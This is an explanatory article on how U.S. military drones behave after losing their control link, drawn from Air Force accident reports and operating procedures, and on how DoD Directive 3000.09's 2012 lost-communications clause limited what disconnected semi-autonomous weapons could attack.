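# Loss-of-communications rules in DoD Directive 3000.09 and lost-link practice for military drones

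## What is a lost link, and what does the directive regulate?

DoD Directive 3000.09 is the United States military's policy on autonomy in weapons, meaning their ability to do on their own some of what a soldier or pilot used to do, up to finding and attacking a target. The Department of Defense first issued it as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) and replaced it with a new version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). According to the campaign group Human Rights Watch, no country had published such a detailed policy before 2012.

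Part of the directive's 2012 version dealt with lost links, a common problem in flying drones. The crew of an armed drone controls it by radio from the ground, sometimes from another continent. The link is lost when that radio connection fails. The drone stays in the air, and for seconds or hours nobody can give it instructions. Its behavior during that time depends on what its designers and crew decided beforehand.

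### How a crew flies a drone by radio

The U.S. Air Force's best-known armed drones are the MQ-1B Predator, now retired, and the larger MQ-9A Reaper. Each needs a pilot, who flies the aircraft, and a sensor operator, who runs the cameras and the laser that guides the missiles. Both crew members sit in a ground control station, a cabin with screens, a throttle and a stick.

Most flights pass between two such crews, an arrangement that the 178th Wing of the Air National Guard calls remote split operations. A small crew near the runway handles takeoff and landing over a line-of-sight link, a direct radio connection that needs a clear path between the aircraft and a ground antenna, so it reaches no farther than the horizon. Once the aircraft is up, a crew in the United States takes over through a satellite relay. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Accident Investigation Board Report,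 MQ-1B, T/N 07-3204*, a Predator left Jalalabad, Afghanistan, at 16:48 Greenwich time on one such flight in June 2011, and a crew at Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri had control of it by 17:02.

By either route, an uplink, or command link, carries the crew's instructions to the aircraft, and a downlink, or return link, brings back video and telemetry. Telemetry is the stream of readings, such as speed, altitude and engine state, that takes the place of a cockpit instrument panel.

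### Lost links and half-lost ones

*UAS Contingency Management*, a study by Fern, Rorie and Shively of how air traffic controllers handle drones in trouble, uses "lost link" for the moment when a pilot can no longer positively control the aircraft because a necessary connection has broken. The uplink to the aircraft and the downlink from it can fail together or separately. Predators and Reapers react automatically only to loss of the uplink, by switching to their emergency mission, a stored route that they should fly on their own.

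Two Predator crashes in early 2016 show why this matters. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report, MQ-1B Predator, T/N 04-3129* describes the first. On 2 February, a crew was landing a Predator when the video and telemetry began to freeze. Twenty seconds later the pilot announced a lost link, but only the downlink had become unusable. The uplink still worked, so the emergency mission never began, and the aircraft kept responding to a crew who could barely see what it was doing. Their inputs put it into a spin about two minutes after the freezing began. The investigator blamed the crash on the crew's failure to run the checklist for an unusable downlink, and added that an underperforming turbocharger had distracted them.

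Five weeks later, another crew made almost the opposite mistake. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report, MQ-1B, T/N 07-3198* (2017), a pilot's console locked up on 8 March at the moment the aircraft's links failed. The crew moved control to the second console, where both links came back for some five to seven seconds and then dropped again. From then on, the crew believed that the Predator was flying its emergency mission home. In fact, the command link had returned without the return link, and the crew had, in the investigator's phrase, "commanded in the blind". The second console's camera zoom lever now controlled the throttle, and it was set all the way back, at idle. The Predator turned away from its route home and descended, as commanded, until it hit the ground.

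Such a half-working connection is a degraded link. The manufacturer concluded that wrong encryption keys on the second console probably caused the March failure. The U.S. Air Force investigator declined to count the lost return link as a significant contributing factor because crews lost it so often. The distinction also matters for policy, since the 2012 text covered degraded communications as well as lost ones. A rule that applies only when a link is "lost" leaves open whether the crew or the aircraft decides that it is, and in both 2016 crashes the crew misjudged the link.

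### Why links fail

Hardware faults often cause lost links. In August 2023, a Reaper landing at Kanoya Air Base in Japan lost its uplink three seconds after touchdown, and the accident destroyed the aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report, MQ-9A, T/N 14-4267* lists a damaged connector on an antenna cable that technicians had replaced ten days earlier, a misaligned ground antenna, and a degraded fiber-optic line between that antenna and the ground station. The crew had experienced link problems daily during the deployment. Nobody could determine why the uplink returned fifteen seconds after it dropped.

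Weather can also break a link. In June 2011, a Predator from Jalalabad was supporting troops under fire, in cloud and close to thunderstorms, when its satellite link went dead nineteen and a half hours into the flight. The U.S. Air Force investigator concluded that lightning had struck the aircraft. Searchers never found it or the Hellfire missile it carried. A ridge between a drone and the ground antenna blocks a line-of-sight link, which is one reason to switch to a satellite early. Some failures remain unexplained. After a Predator vanished in September 2017, officials had too little evidence to say why its satellite link had broken, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lost Satellite Link Leads to Predator Disappearance in CENTCOM* reported.

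One drone unit can also accidentally cut off another's link. In September 2020, a Reaper was rolling down a runway in Kuwait after landing when another unit tried to launch a second Reaper on the same line-of-sight frequency, which a revised frequency plan no longer allowed that unit to use. The landing aircraft rolled into the beam of the other unit's antenna and received two uplinks at once, so it could not receive usable commands from its own crew or anyone else. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released* puts the loss at about $42 million.

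An enemy can deliberately do what that unit did by accident. Jamming means transmitting on the receiver's frequency with enough power to drown out the real signal. Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. Encryption makes commands hard to forge, but it does not protect against jamming.

An aircraft cannot easily tell these causes apart. According to the U.S. Air Force report on the Kanoya crash, the Reaper's flight computer starts its lost-link routine once the uplink has been gone for a set time. A bad cable, a hill and a jammer can all cause the same loss of signal. The response designers choose therefore has to work for all of them, including when an enemy cuts the link because the response would help them.

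Losing satellite navigation is a different failure from losing the control link, though a jammer may cause both. A navigation receiver, such as one for GPS, calculates the aircraft's position from signals that satellites broadcast to everyone, and those signals carry no orders for the drone. If a drone loses GPS but keeps its control link, its crew can still steer by the video and decide about targets. If it loses the link but keeps GPS, it can follow a stored route, but no human can choose a target for it or call off an attack. Losing both is worst, because a route made of map positions is of little use when the drone can't reliably determine its own position. It can fall back on inertial sensors, which estimate position from the aircraft's movements, but their error grows with time. Spoofed navigation signals add the danger that the drone flies to the wrong place without detecting the error.

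Both versions of the directive list communications degradation, jamming and spoofing as separate causes in their definition of failure, along with human error, software faults and decoys.

### Flying, selecting, engaging

The word "autonomous" is confusing here because it can describe quite different tasks. Bentley (2022) writes in *361st Expeditionary Attack Squadron MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* that a Reaper that has lost communications can fly autonomously to a preprogrammed area until its crew regains control. This ability does not make the Reaper an autonomous weapon. Flying is a separate task from selecting a target, which means choosing a particular vehicle or group of vehicles to attack, and from engaging it, which means using force against it. A machine may do any of these without doing the others. For example, a missile that steers itself onto a tank chosen by a gunner has not selected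 its target.

The directive classifies weapons by whether a person or the machine selects the targets. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only the targets, or the specific target groups, that an operator has selected. In the department's example, the "fire and forget" missile, an operator picks the target and launches, and the missile's seeker then finds the target and guides the missile to it. A semi-autonomous system may handle tasks such as tracking and identifying possible targets, ranking those already selected and timing the shot, provided that a person decides what to attack. Some fire-and-forget missiles switch on their seekers only after launch. These count as semi-autonomous only if the crew fires them in such a way that the seeker will probably find only the selected targets in its view.

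An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. For example, an officer might launch a munition into an area to find and destroy tanks of a certain model. The officer has chosen a kind of target, but no particular tank. In 2023, the Department of Defense clarified that a specific target group must be a discrete one, such as a particular tank formation, and that a type of target does not count. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the previous text, regards this as the most significant clarification in the new one in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*.

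In an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system ("human-supervised" in the 2012 text), a person watches over the weapon and can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. Aegis, the combat system U.S. Navy ships use to defend themselves against aircraft and missiles, can work this way. The supervisor does not approve each shot, because an attack by many fast missiles may leave no time to do so. Aegis also has modes with less autonomy, so whether the label applies can depend on the mode the crew has chosen. Supervision requires a connection to the weapon. A sailor aboard the ship has one that is hard to jam, but if the supervisor is far away and the link drops, the weapon can still select and engage targets and nobody can stop it.

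Human Rights Watch considers armed Predators and Reapers semi-autonomous, which brings the aircraft under the directive. The directive does not cover the laser-guided Hellfire missiles that Predators carry, because it excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, and the department names laser-guided munitions as an example.

### What kind of document the directive is

A directive is an order from the department's leadership to the department. Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter signed the 2012 text and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks the 2023 one. Both set out, as Scharre describes it, what the military services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and the defense agencies must do about autonomy in weapons. The directive is neither a statute nor a treaty, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, and it does not bind other countries. The law of war applies to American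 weapons with or without the directive, which adds a requirement for legal review. The 2012 version would have expired on 21 November 2022 if not renewed, and the 2023 version can remain in effect for at most ten years.

The directive's central demand is that designers leave the people who command and operate a weapon "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. Readers often mistake this for a ban on autonomous weapons. In February 2021 an Army colonel working on defenses against drones said that existing policy required a human within the decision cycle to authorize an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes him and says he was "simply wrong". Most autonomous weapons do need a senior review, in which top Pentagon officials approve them before development and again before fielding. Laboratory work,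 early prototypes and field experiments come before the first approval, and Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters that the directive did not cover them, according to Breaking Defense.

The directive also does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it does not govern what a surveillance drone without weapons does after losing its link. It excludes cyber weapons, mines and unguided munitions too. The Central Intelligence Agency has used armed drones extensively, but it is not part of the Defense Department, so the directive would not cover a lost link on a CIA drone even if the military flew the same aircraft. Human Rights Watch pointed out in 2023 that no policy on autonomous weapons covered the whole U.S. government.

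### The two defaults

When a drone loses its link, it returns to base or waits. Fern and colleagues describe the usual arrangement as a pre-programmed path back to base, where a crew can regain control over a line-of-sight link, though the details vary with the aircraft and the mission. This default flight behavior comes from engineers, flight manuals and mission planning. The directive contains no rule about where an aircraft should go.

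By default, a drone that loses its link also doesn't select or engage new targets, and in 2012 the Pentagon made this a design requirement for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. A Predator meets the requirement without any design changes. When its crew is disconnected, nobody can select a target and the aircraft has no software that could do it for them, so it holds its fire as it flies home. The requirement begins to constrain design when a weapon has software that can recognize targets without help, because such a weapon could keep attacking after the link is lost.

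## What does a Predator or Reaper do when its link drops?

A Predator or Reaper that loses its command link should leave its task and fly its emergency mission, the stored route towards home. A pilot enters this route and later pilots revise it during the flight, so an aircraft without a link may be following instructions a pilot wrote hours earlier for a different place. Much of the procedure is meant to keep those instructions current. The rest is meant to make the aircraft start following them and to have a crew at the airfield ready to take over.

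### Entering the route and keeping it current

The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023) sets binding rules for every Air Force, Reserve and Air National Guard Reaper crew. Before each flight, crews must plan the emergency mission, along with fuel, weather and possible diversion airfields. The briefing must cover the emergency mission again whenever a new crew takes over in the air. Crews change often on long flights. A Predator that disappeared over Afghanistan in July 2011 was on its fifth crew after nineteen hours, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* of the loss.

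The route consists of waypoints, map positions that the aircraft visits in order. At least once an hour, a Reaper crew must check the status of the emergency mission, along with the fuel, engine, electrical system and datalink. The pilot must also reroute the emergency mission around bad weather, threats, high ground and restricted airspace. The airfield's antenna typically reaches 70 nautical miles (130 kilometers). On the way home from beyond that range, the pilot must delete each waypoint as the aircraft passes it, until the whole remaining route is within range. Otherwise, a Reaper that lost its link close to the runway could fly back to waypoints it had passed hours before. Crews must delete the waypoints even if they plan to land the aircraft automatically over the satellite link, which newer Reaper software allows.

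A Reaper crashed in the Middle East on 6 May 2017 after losing its signal, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force investigation finds Reaper crashed after signal lost* (2018). The airfield crew had taken control to land it after a mission. The pilot sent it an updated emergency mission, which never arrived. Another Reaper on the ground was transmitting at high power and interfered with the signal, and the pilot had also switched off an onboard modem that carried one of the aircraft's links to the crew. About a minute later, the crew followed the usual emergency procedure and cut the uplink.

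The onboard routine then worked, and the aircraft flew away from the airfield on the old route its pilots had stored. The mission crew had not deleted any waypoints before handing it over, and the aircraft did not have enough fuel to visit them all and come back. It crashed two hours and 13 minutes later. The Air Force put the loss at $10.3 million and recovered no wreckage. The investigators blamed the interference and the failure to get a new emergency mission to the aircraft. They also found that the mission crew's habit of leaving old waypoints in place was a substantial contributing factor.

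The Air Force's operating manual gives no single lost-link altitude or holding time for all Reapers. Each unit's local rules set the initial altitude, and the Reaper's flight manual covers the details of the flight profile. When flying low, which the operating manual defines as 5,000 feet above the ground or less, crews must stay at least one nautical mile from any terrain that rises to within 1,000 feet of the aircraft's altitude. They must calculate that margin for the worst case, in which the link fails and wind pushes the aircraft sideways as it turns towards the start of its emergency mission. They therefore add the turn radius to the margin and choose a starting point that keeps the turn clear of high ground.

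A Reaper already flying a planned route, with an up-to-date emergency mission to match, doesn't need this extra margin because it continues along that route when the link drops. A Reaper with external fuel tanks needs more room than usual because it climbs more slowly and turns more widely. In air-to-air exercises, crews have to explain their emergency mission to the other participants, who otherwise would not know where a disconnected Reaper would turn.

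### Why crews cut what remains of the link

The emergency mission should start whether the command link fails or the crew cuts it deliberately, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2017) on a Predator that crashed on 7 January 2016. Crews cut the link by muting, which means they stop sending commands to the aircraft.

The checklist for a lost satellite link relies on this. When the displays froze in July 2011, the Predator's crew followed a checklist that told them to disable the command link control and mute the command link. Crews therefore break the rest of the connection on purpose, so that the aircraft turns for home instead of carrying out commands whose effects they can't see.

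Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Weak Link* describes an April 2015 accident at a base in the Middle East that shows what a stray command can do. A Predator was accelerating down the runway with a poor signal. Its pilot had stayed on the default frequency when procedure called for a change, the ground transmitter was working badly, and two other transmitters were using the same or a similar frequency. The aircraft drifted left, and the pilot pushed the rudder to the right. The signal then dropped out, and the Predator tried to take off by itself, which is its lost-link response during a takeoff run.

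The sensor operator should have immediately carried out a procedure that keeps leftover commands from interfering with that response, but was slow to do so. During the delay, the signal briefly came back and delivered the right-rudder command. The Predator swerved towards the right edge of the runway, lost the signal again, tried a second time to take off and ran onto uneven ground, where it lost its landing gear and tails. The damage came to about $4.66 million.

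Muting was also central to the crash of 8 March 2016, in which a crew thought its Predator was flying home while it was descending with its throttle at idle. The console froze at about 14:54 Greenwich time, while the pilot was trying to update an emergency-mission waypoint that the aircraft had already passed. The lost-link checklist began with disabling the command link, which the frozen console could not do. So the crew followed the checklist for a frozen console, which moved control to the second console at about 15:06. For a few seconds both links worked, and the display showed the Predator heading south on its emergency mission.

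Then the station that relayed the crew's signal to the satellite muted the command link, as the lost-link checklist called for. This should have kept the aircraft on its way home, but an instructor in the cabin asked the station to unmute the link. Only the command link returned, and the Predator turned back northwest, the last heading the pilot had set. Air traffic control lost radar contact with it at 15:14, and it probably hit the ground at about 15:21.

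The U.S. Air Force investigator faulted the checklists, neither of which covered both failures at once, and found the instructor's unplanned visit had added to the confusion. The pilot, who had 74 hours in the Predator, and the instructor each thought the other was in charge. The loss came to $4,216,800.

### Searching for the aircraft

After the checklist, crews report the lost link to the agencies that control the airspace, ask radar operators to find the aircraft, and ask the launch and recovery crew at the airfield to pick it up by line-of-sight antenna when it comes within range. The Predator of July 2011 lost its return link at 19:53 Greenwich time, while flying level about 20 nautical miles from the airfield crew. The mission crew reached air traffic control at 19:56 and the airfield crew at 20:05, but neither could find the aircraft. At 23:04, when they estimated its fuel must have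 run out, officers at the wing's operations center reported that it had crashed.

Nobody ever found the Predator, which the Air Force valued at about $4.4 million, and the Air Force investigator could not determine why it was lost. The only known fault was a failed navigation unit, and the aircraft had flown normally on the backup for thirteen hours. It did not fly its emergency mission. The radar search began three minutes after the link dropped and did not find the aircraft, which suggested to the investigator that it might no longer have been flying. If so, the lost link was the first sign of a crash, and no stored route could have helped.

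The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes a similar search after the unexplained loss of a Predator on 4 September 2017. The link failed at 17:01 Greenwich time, within a minute of a new crew sitting down, when the aircraft was at 13,000 feet and about 16 hours into its mission. The crew ran the checklist and contacted radar facilities and a nearby fighter. They searched around the last known position and along the emergency route, where the Predator should have been, but no one detected it with certainty. Engineers who examined the ground station's data logs found no malfunction. The aircraft, which had flown more than 25,000 hours and was worth $4.09 million, is still missing. It may have crashed at once, strayed, or flown its route undetected.

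The handover to the airfield crew can work even when the aircraft is failing. In December 2014, a Reaper's starter-generator broke down, leaving it on battery power. Its crew shut off nonessential equipment, programmed a route to an airfield crew that could take it in an emergency, and then deliberately switched off the satellite link. The airfield crew established an uplink and gained control. By then, according to the U.S. Air Force, the battery voltage was too low for a safe landing, and supervisors had the crew ditch the aircraft in the mountains.

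### Weapons on board

The Reaper operating manual contains no rule for weapons on an aircraft that has lost its link. Its weapons rules are written for a crew with a working connection. The crew must positively identify the target before releasing a weapon, and must keep the master arm switch and the trigger off until they intend to release one. If the link drops in ordinary flight, both switches are therefore off. Launching a missile would require a person to operate both, and the crew cannot operate either without the link.

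This protection has a gap. Between repeated attack runs, crews may leave the master arm switch on "Armed" unless range or theater rules forbid it. The manual does not cover what happens to that setting aboard the aircraft if the link fails between two runs, though somebody would still have to pull the trigger. Its closest thing to a rule about links and weapons concerns the laser. During practice attacks, a momentary interruption can switch the laser from its training mode to the mode that marks real targets, so a crew that notices an interruption must make the laser safe and reset it.

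If the link failed while a missile was in flight, the sensor operator could no longer hold the guiding laser on the target or move it away. The manual does not cover this case. It refers crews to a separate weapons-delivery manual and to two volumes on tactics, one of them classified secret, and any rule for this case may be there.

The accident reports contain no instance of a weapon firing after a link had dropped, but armed aircraft did lose their links. The Predator lost in July 2011 and the one that lightning struck a month earlier each carried one Hellfire, and neither missile was found. The Air Force's cost estimates for the two Predators it lost in January and March 2016 also include munitions. When an armed aircraft returns, the manual requires a ground crew to make its weapons safe before it taxis back. If it crashes, it can leave a live missile on the ground, and the public record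 suggests that this is the practical danger of losing the link to an armed drone. Over the United States, training with armed drones outside restricted or warning areas needs the approval of the Secretary of Defense, which limits this risk.

### Faults that take the link and the route together

The emergency mission is a program aboard the aircraft, so it needs a working flight computer, navigation, controls and engine. In several crashes, a single fault both cut the link and left the aircraft unable to fly home.

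On 21 August 2017, a Predator flying from Incirlik Air Base lost its satellite link at 13,000 feet over southeastern Turkey. The crew was still troubleshooting the link when radar controllers reported that the aircraft had crashed. In the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the investigator concluded that the primary control module, a critical part of the flight controls, had failed and left the aircraft unable to keep flying. The manufacturer's examination had also pointed to that module, which technicians had installed six days earlier to replace one that malfunctioned in routine checks. There was no evidence that the Predator had tried to fly its emergency mission. Air Force Times' *That second Predator crash in four days back in 2017* (2019) instead gave the loss of the link as the cause.

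The same kind of module failed on the Predator that crashed on 7 January 2016, but this time the emergency mission did start. A breakdown in the flight computer's memory set off a burst of warnings that the crew had never seen before. They turned the aircraft towards its base and kept control for another two or three minutes, until the computer reset and the command link dropped. By then the fault had probably corrupted the stored route. The crew still had video and could watch the Predator fail to follow its planned emergency route, turn slightly right and descend towards a position and altitude that nobody had chosen.

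The crew followed the checklist and had the command link muted, but this did not help because muting only switches the aircraft to its emergency mission, which was the problem. The aircraft hit the ground 15 to 20 minutes after the first warnings, at a cost of $5,090,368. The U.S. Air Force investigator found that the crew had responded correctly and could not have recovered the aircraft.

Fire and faulty navigation have also kept drones from flying their lost-link profiles. On 22 June 2015, a fuel leak caught fire in a Predator's engine compartment and damaged the electrical system, the datalink and the flight controls. The engine then failed, and the U.S. Air Force investigator concluded that the damage had prevented the aircraft from flying its lost-link profile. In 2013, a Reaper flown by a crew at Hancock Field in New York lost both satellite and inertial navigation, and the autopilot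 received invalid data about the aircraft's attitude (its tilt and pitch). The link dropped while the crew was turning the aircraft around. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *System Malfunctions Led to Reaper Crash*, the aircraft could not sense its attitude and became uncontrollable.

Rules about lost communications assume that the aircraft has lost only its radio link and is otherwise working, but in these crashes a more serious problem caused the loss of contact.

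### Other drones, other defaults

When the Army's RQ-7B Shadow, a much smaller reconnaissance drone, loses its link, it waits at a holding point instead of flying home as a Reaper would. The undated *RQ-7B Adverse Procedures* gives the steps for flights under a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) waiver. If the link does not return within 15 seconds, the Shadow flies straight to a fixed "Lost-Link Holding and Ditch Point" and circles there at 2,000 feet above the ground, or at its assigned altitude if that is lower.

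If the link has not come back after an hour, the engine stops and a parachute brings the Shadow down. The parachute system does not work below 500 feet or above 2,000, so the aircraft has to hold between those altitudes. Operators load the whole procedure before launch. If they lose voice communications but the datalink still works, they can also send the aircraft to the same point and then fly it to a landing.

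The Shadow's default makes it less likely to get home, but its operators know where it will come down and roughly when. A Reaper's default keeps the chance of a normal landing, but if its route is wrong it can fly for hours before it runs out of fuel, as the one in May 2017 did. The Shadow is cheap enough for its operators to accept the greater risk of losing it, and its parachute limits the damage. Neither that risk nor a parachute is practical for an aircraft that weighs several tons and costs over $10 million.

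Larger drones follow no common procedure either. Fern and colleagues at San Jose State University and NASA found that no standard existed for flights in American civil airspace, and that each operator agreed its own procedure with the FAA for a particular aircraft and mission. They drew three lost-link procedures then in use from a Reaper flight manual, a joint military planning document and interviews with drone pilots. In two of them, the drone turned back along its route, either one minute or eight minutes after losing the link. In the third, it continued on its planned course and returned to its planned altitude.

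The researchers then tested whether the choice of lost-link procedure affected air traffic controllers. Twelve retired controllers each handled a busy simulated sector of Southern California airspace containing one drone modeled on a Predator. Each completed ten 17-minute runs, two for each of the three lost-link procedures, two for an emergency landing and two in which nothing went wrong. The researchers counted how often aircraft came closer than the legal minimum of three nautical miles sideways or 1,000 feet vertically. This happened an average of 0.60 times per run across all conditions, with a high of 0.83 when the drone turned back after one minute and a low of 0.46 for the emergency landing. These differences were not statistically significant, nor were those in workload or in how quickly traffic passed through the sector.

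The study had only twelve participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The simulated drone always did what its program specified, and a scripted operator called the controllers as soon as the link failed. The experiment therefore shows only that experienced controllers can cope with several different procedures, as long as the drone follows the one it was given and somebody tells them about it. Real drones have not always followed their procedures. Incident reports from civil airspace include drones that left their assigned altitude or changed heading unexpectedly after losing their links.

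### Drones that went somewhere else

Fern and colleagues name two aircraft that did not follow their lost-link procedures as their crews expected. One was an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, which flew into the restricted airspace around Washington in 2010. The other was an RQ-170, a stealth reconnaissance drone that the United States lost over Iran in 2011. American officials attributed that loss to a malfunction, while Iran said its forces had brought the aircraft down by electronic means. The difference matters because spoofed navigation signals can lead a drone astray even while it follows its stored route.

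In September 2009, a U.S. Air Force fighter shot down an armed Reaper over northern Afghanistan. The Reaper's crew had lost control of it, it was on course to leave the country, and commanders had no other way to stop it. The emergency mission is meant to make such shootdowns unnecessary.

### Why the record gives no failure rate

In almost all of these accidents, the emergency mission failed, never began or did not bring the aircraft home. The accident reports would show this pattern even if the procedure worked nearly every time, because the Air Force investigates aircraft that are destroyed, damaged or missing. A Reaper that loses its link, flies its route and lands under the control of the airfield crew leaves no such report. Calculating a failure rate would require the total number of lost links, including the uneventful ones, which none of the reports gives.

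The only hint of how often links drop is the March 2016 investigator's remark about how frequently crews lost the return link. It doesn't help much, because losing the return link alone does not start the emergency mission, but it suggests that most link problems ended without an accident.

The record also leaves out drones that strayed and came back undamaged, as some in civil airspace did. When the wreck is missing, investigators cannot tell whether the aircraft tried to fly its route. Older reports are more likely to leave the cause open because the standard of proof was higher. The investigator of the July 2011 loss had to establish a cause by "clear and convincing evidence", while investigators from the mid-2010s onwards needed only to show that a cause was more likely than not.

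Not every drone loss is a lost-link case. On 31 August 2025, the Air Force lost a Reaper in the Middle East after a damaged wire cut off its fuel, although its link was working. *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* (White, 2026) reports that the crew kept control of the aircraft for nearly ten minutes without engine power and made a forced landing, after which American forces destroyed what remained.

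## What did the 2012 directive require after a loss of communications?

The 2012 directive's rule on what a weapon could attack after losing communications was a single sentence in paragraph 4.c.(1), the lost-communications clause. It required designers to build semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms so that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapons would not select and attack any target an authorized operator had not already chosen.

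The clause was a condition on the permission in the sentence before it, which allowed the military to use semi-autonomous weapons to apply lethal force.

### The clause, phrase by phrase

The clause covered semi-autonomous weapons "onboard or integrated with unmanned platforms". The Department of Defense defined an unmanned platform as one whose operator is not physically on it, whether it operates in the air, on land, on or under water, or in space. The clause therefore applied to armed robot boats as well as drones. It did not apply to missiles on crewed fighters, even though a fighter's crew has no more control over a fire-and-forget missile after launch than a drone's operator does. The directive did not define "integrated with", but the phrase probably included weapons whose sensors or fire-control software were partly elsewhere, such as in a ground station.

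The rule applied to "degraded or lost communications", whatever the cause. The directive did not specify how long an outage had to last, how poor the signal had to be, or which link counted. "Degraded" ordinarily includes half-working links like those in the 2016 Predator crashes, so a designer could not have argued that a drone with a barely usable link was still connected and free to act. Losing GPS alone would probably not have counted, because the control link would still work.

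The clause forbade a disconnected drone to "autonomously select and engage" new targets. The directive's glossary defined target selection as the determination that a target, or a specific group of targets, is to be engaged. Searching for, tracking and identifying targets are separate activities, so the drone could keep doing all three. It could also compile a list of possible targets and show it to the crew when the link came back.

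The exception was for targets "previously selected by an authorized human operator". The directive did not limit how long beforehand the operator could have selected them. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon refers only to a human operator, not an authorized one. The drafters may have added "authorized" to the exception because an enemy who hijacked a link could otherwise have counted as an operator. Elsewhere, the directive required safeguards against losing control of a weapon to "unauthorized parties".

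The clause set a design requirement for lost communications that the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon did not. By definition, such a weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, with or without a link, but the definition depends on what the weapon "is intended" to do. Suppose a drone's software finds targets and waits for the operator to approve each one. Its programmers still have to decide whether it holds fire or attacks if no answer arrives. Under the definition alone, an official might have called attacking a rare backup in a weapon that was intended to work with an operator, but the clause ruled that option out.

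The clause was about design, but a related provision applied it to operations. The heads of the combatant commands, which run American military operations around the world, had to ensure that nobody used or modified a weapon in a way that broke the paragraph's conditions without specific approval. A unit needed that approval before it could lawfully change a drone's software in the field to let it attack targets no operator had selected when the link dropped.

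### One truck, one lost link

Suppose a drone with target-recognition software and missiles that home in by themselves is flying over a road with two trucks on it. The operator enters an order to attack the leading truck, but the link fails before the missile launches.

The clause let the drone finish this attack. The directive allowed a semi-autonomous weapon to follow the truck, choose when to fire and launch a missile that steered itself to the target. If the operator had selected both trucks as a group, the drone could have attacked both. The directive did not require the drone to attack, so a designer could have made it drop the attack and fly home instead, and a commander's rules of engagement might have required that.

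If the operator had selected only the first truck, the drone was not allowed to attack the second after losing communications, even if the first had disappeared and the second was the same model carrying the same cargo. The drone was also not allowed to attack an anti-aircraft gun that opened fire on it, since the operator had never selected the gun.

The clause did not distinguish between a target selected ten seconds before the link failed and one selected three hours before. It also did not address changed circumstances. If the truck stopped outside a clinic, an operator with a working link might have called off the attack, but the disconnected drone had only the original order. The law of war still applied to the people who had sent the drone, so they had to consider this risk beforehand.

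Identifying the selected truck could also be difficult. If it drove under a bridge and two similar trucks came out, the drone's software could only estimate which one the operator had meant. The directive did not prescribe what an operator had to do to select a target. Under the glossary's definition, marking the truck for tracking would not have been enough, because the operator had not yet determined that it was to be engaged. But a spoken order, a mouse click or a description typed in before takeoff might all have counted.

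### The duty to finish in time, stop or ask

Another provision, paragraph 4.a.(1)(b), partly addressed timing. Testing, training and doctrine had to ensure that a weapon completed its engagements within a period consistent with what its commander and operator intended or, if it could not, ended the engagement or sought an operator's input before continuing. This applied to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon under the directive, on crewed and uncrewed platforms, whether or not a link had failed.

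If the operator expected the drone to hit the truck within a minute or two, but the truck then spent half an hour in a tunnel, the drone would have had to stop the attack or request operator input. Without a link it could not request input, so it had to stop, at least until the connection came back. The clause limited which targets a disconnected weapon could attack, and the duty limited how long it could keep trying. Neither gave a figure, so the time limit depended on designers building one in and on somebody choosing a sensible value before the flight.

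The United States cited this duty in a paper that the United Nations (2018) published during talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The citation appears in a passage on mechanisms that make weapons destroy or deactivate themselves to reduce the danger to civilians. These mechanisms are a reasonable comparison because a self-destruct timer also works without a communications link.

The directive's lost-communications clause covered only semi-autonomous weapons. For fully autonomous ones, the closest thing to a lost-link rule was the duty to stop or ask for human input. The directive did not specify what a supervised autonomous weapon should do if it lost its connection to its supervisor. This mattered less in practice at the time because, as Scharre and Horowitz (2015) pointed out in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the people supervising existing systems of this kind were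 on the same ship, vehicle or base and could switch them off by hand.

### Was the clause a ban?

The clause said weapons "must be designed" to comply, but it determined only which approval route a weapon took. Under paragraph 4.c, three classes of weapon could go through the Pentagon's ordinary acquisition procedures. The first was semi-autonomous weapons that met the lost-communications condition. The second was supervised autonomous weapons that defended crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and did not select people as targets. The third was autonomous weapons that used non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic jamming, against equipment.

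Anything else fell under paragraph 4.d and needed senior review, which in 2012 meant approval by the under secretary for policy, the under secretary then in charge of acquisition, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The United States could therefore have fielded a drone built to choose new targets after losing its link if all three approved.

Before development, the reviewing officials had to confirm that the design allowed for appropriate human judgment, that the weapon would finish its attacks in time or else stop or seek operator input, and that its safeguards would limit failures. They also needed a preliminary legal review and a realistic test plan that accounted for enemy interference. Before fielding, they needed the test results, evidence that operators were properly trained and understood the weapon's limits, and a completed legal review. None of these conditions prohibited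 the weapon from choosing new targets without a communications link.

The Congressional Research Service (2022) reported that senior review covered "certain types of semi-autonomous" weapons as well as autonomous ones. Paragraph 4.c.(1) set no condition for semi-autonomous weapons other than the lost-communications requirement, so the semi-autonomous weapons that needed review were those on unmanned platforms that did not meet it.

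In cases of "urgent military operational need", a term the directive did not define, the three officials could ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review's requirements, except for the legal review. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) called this a "loophole within this loophole".

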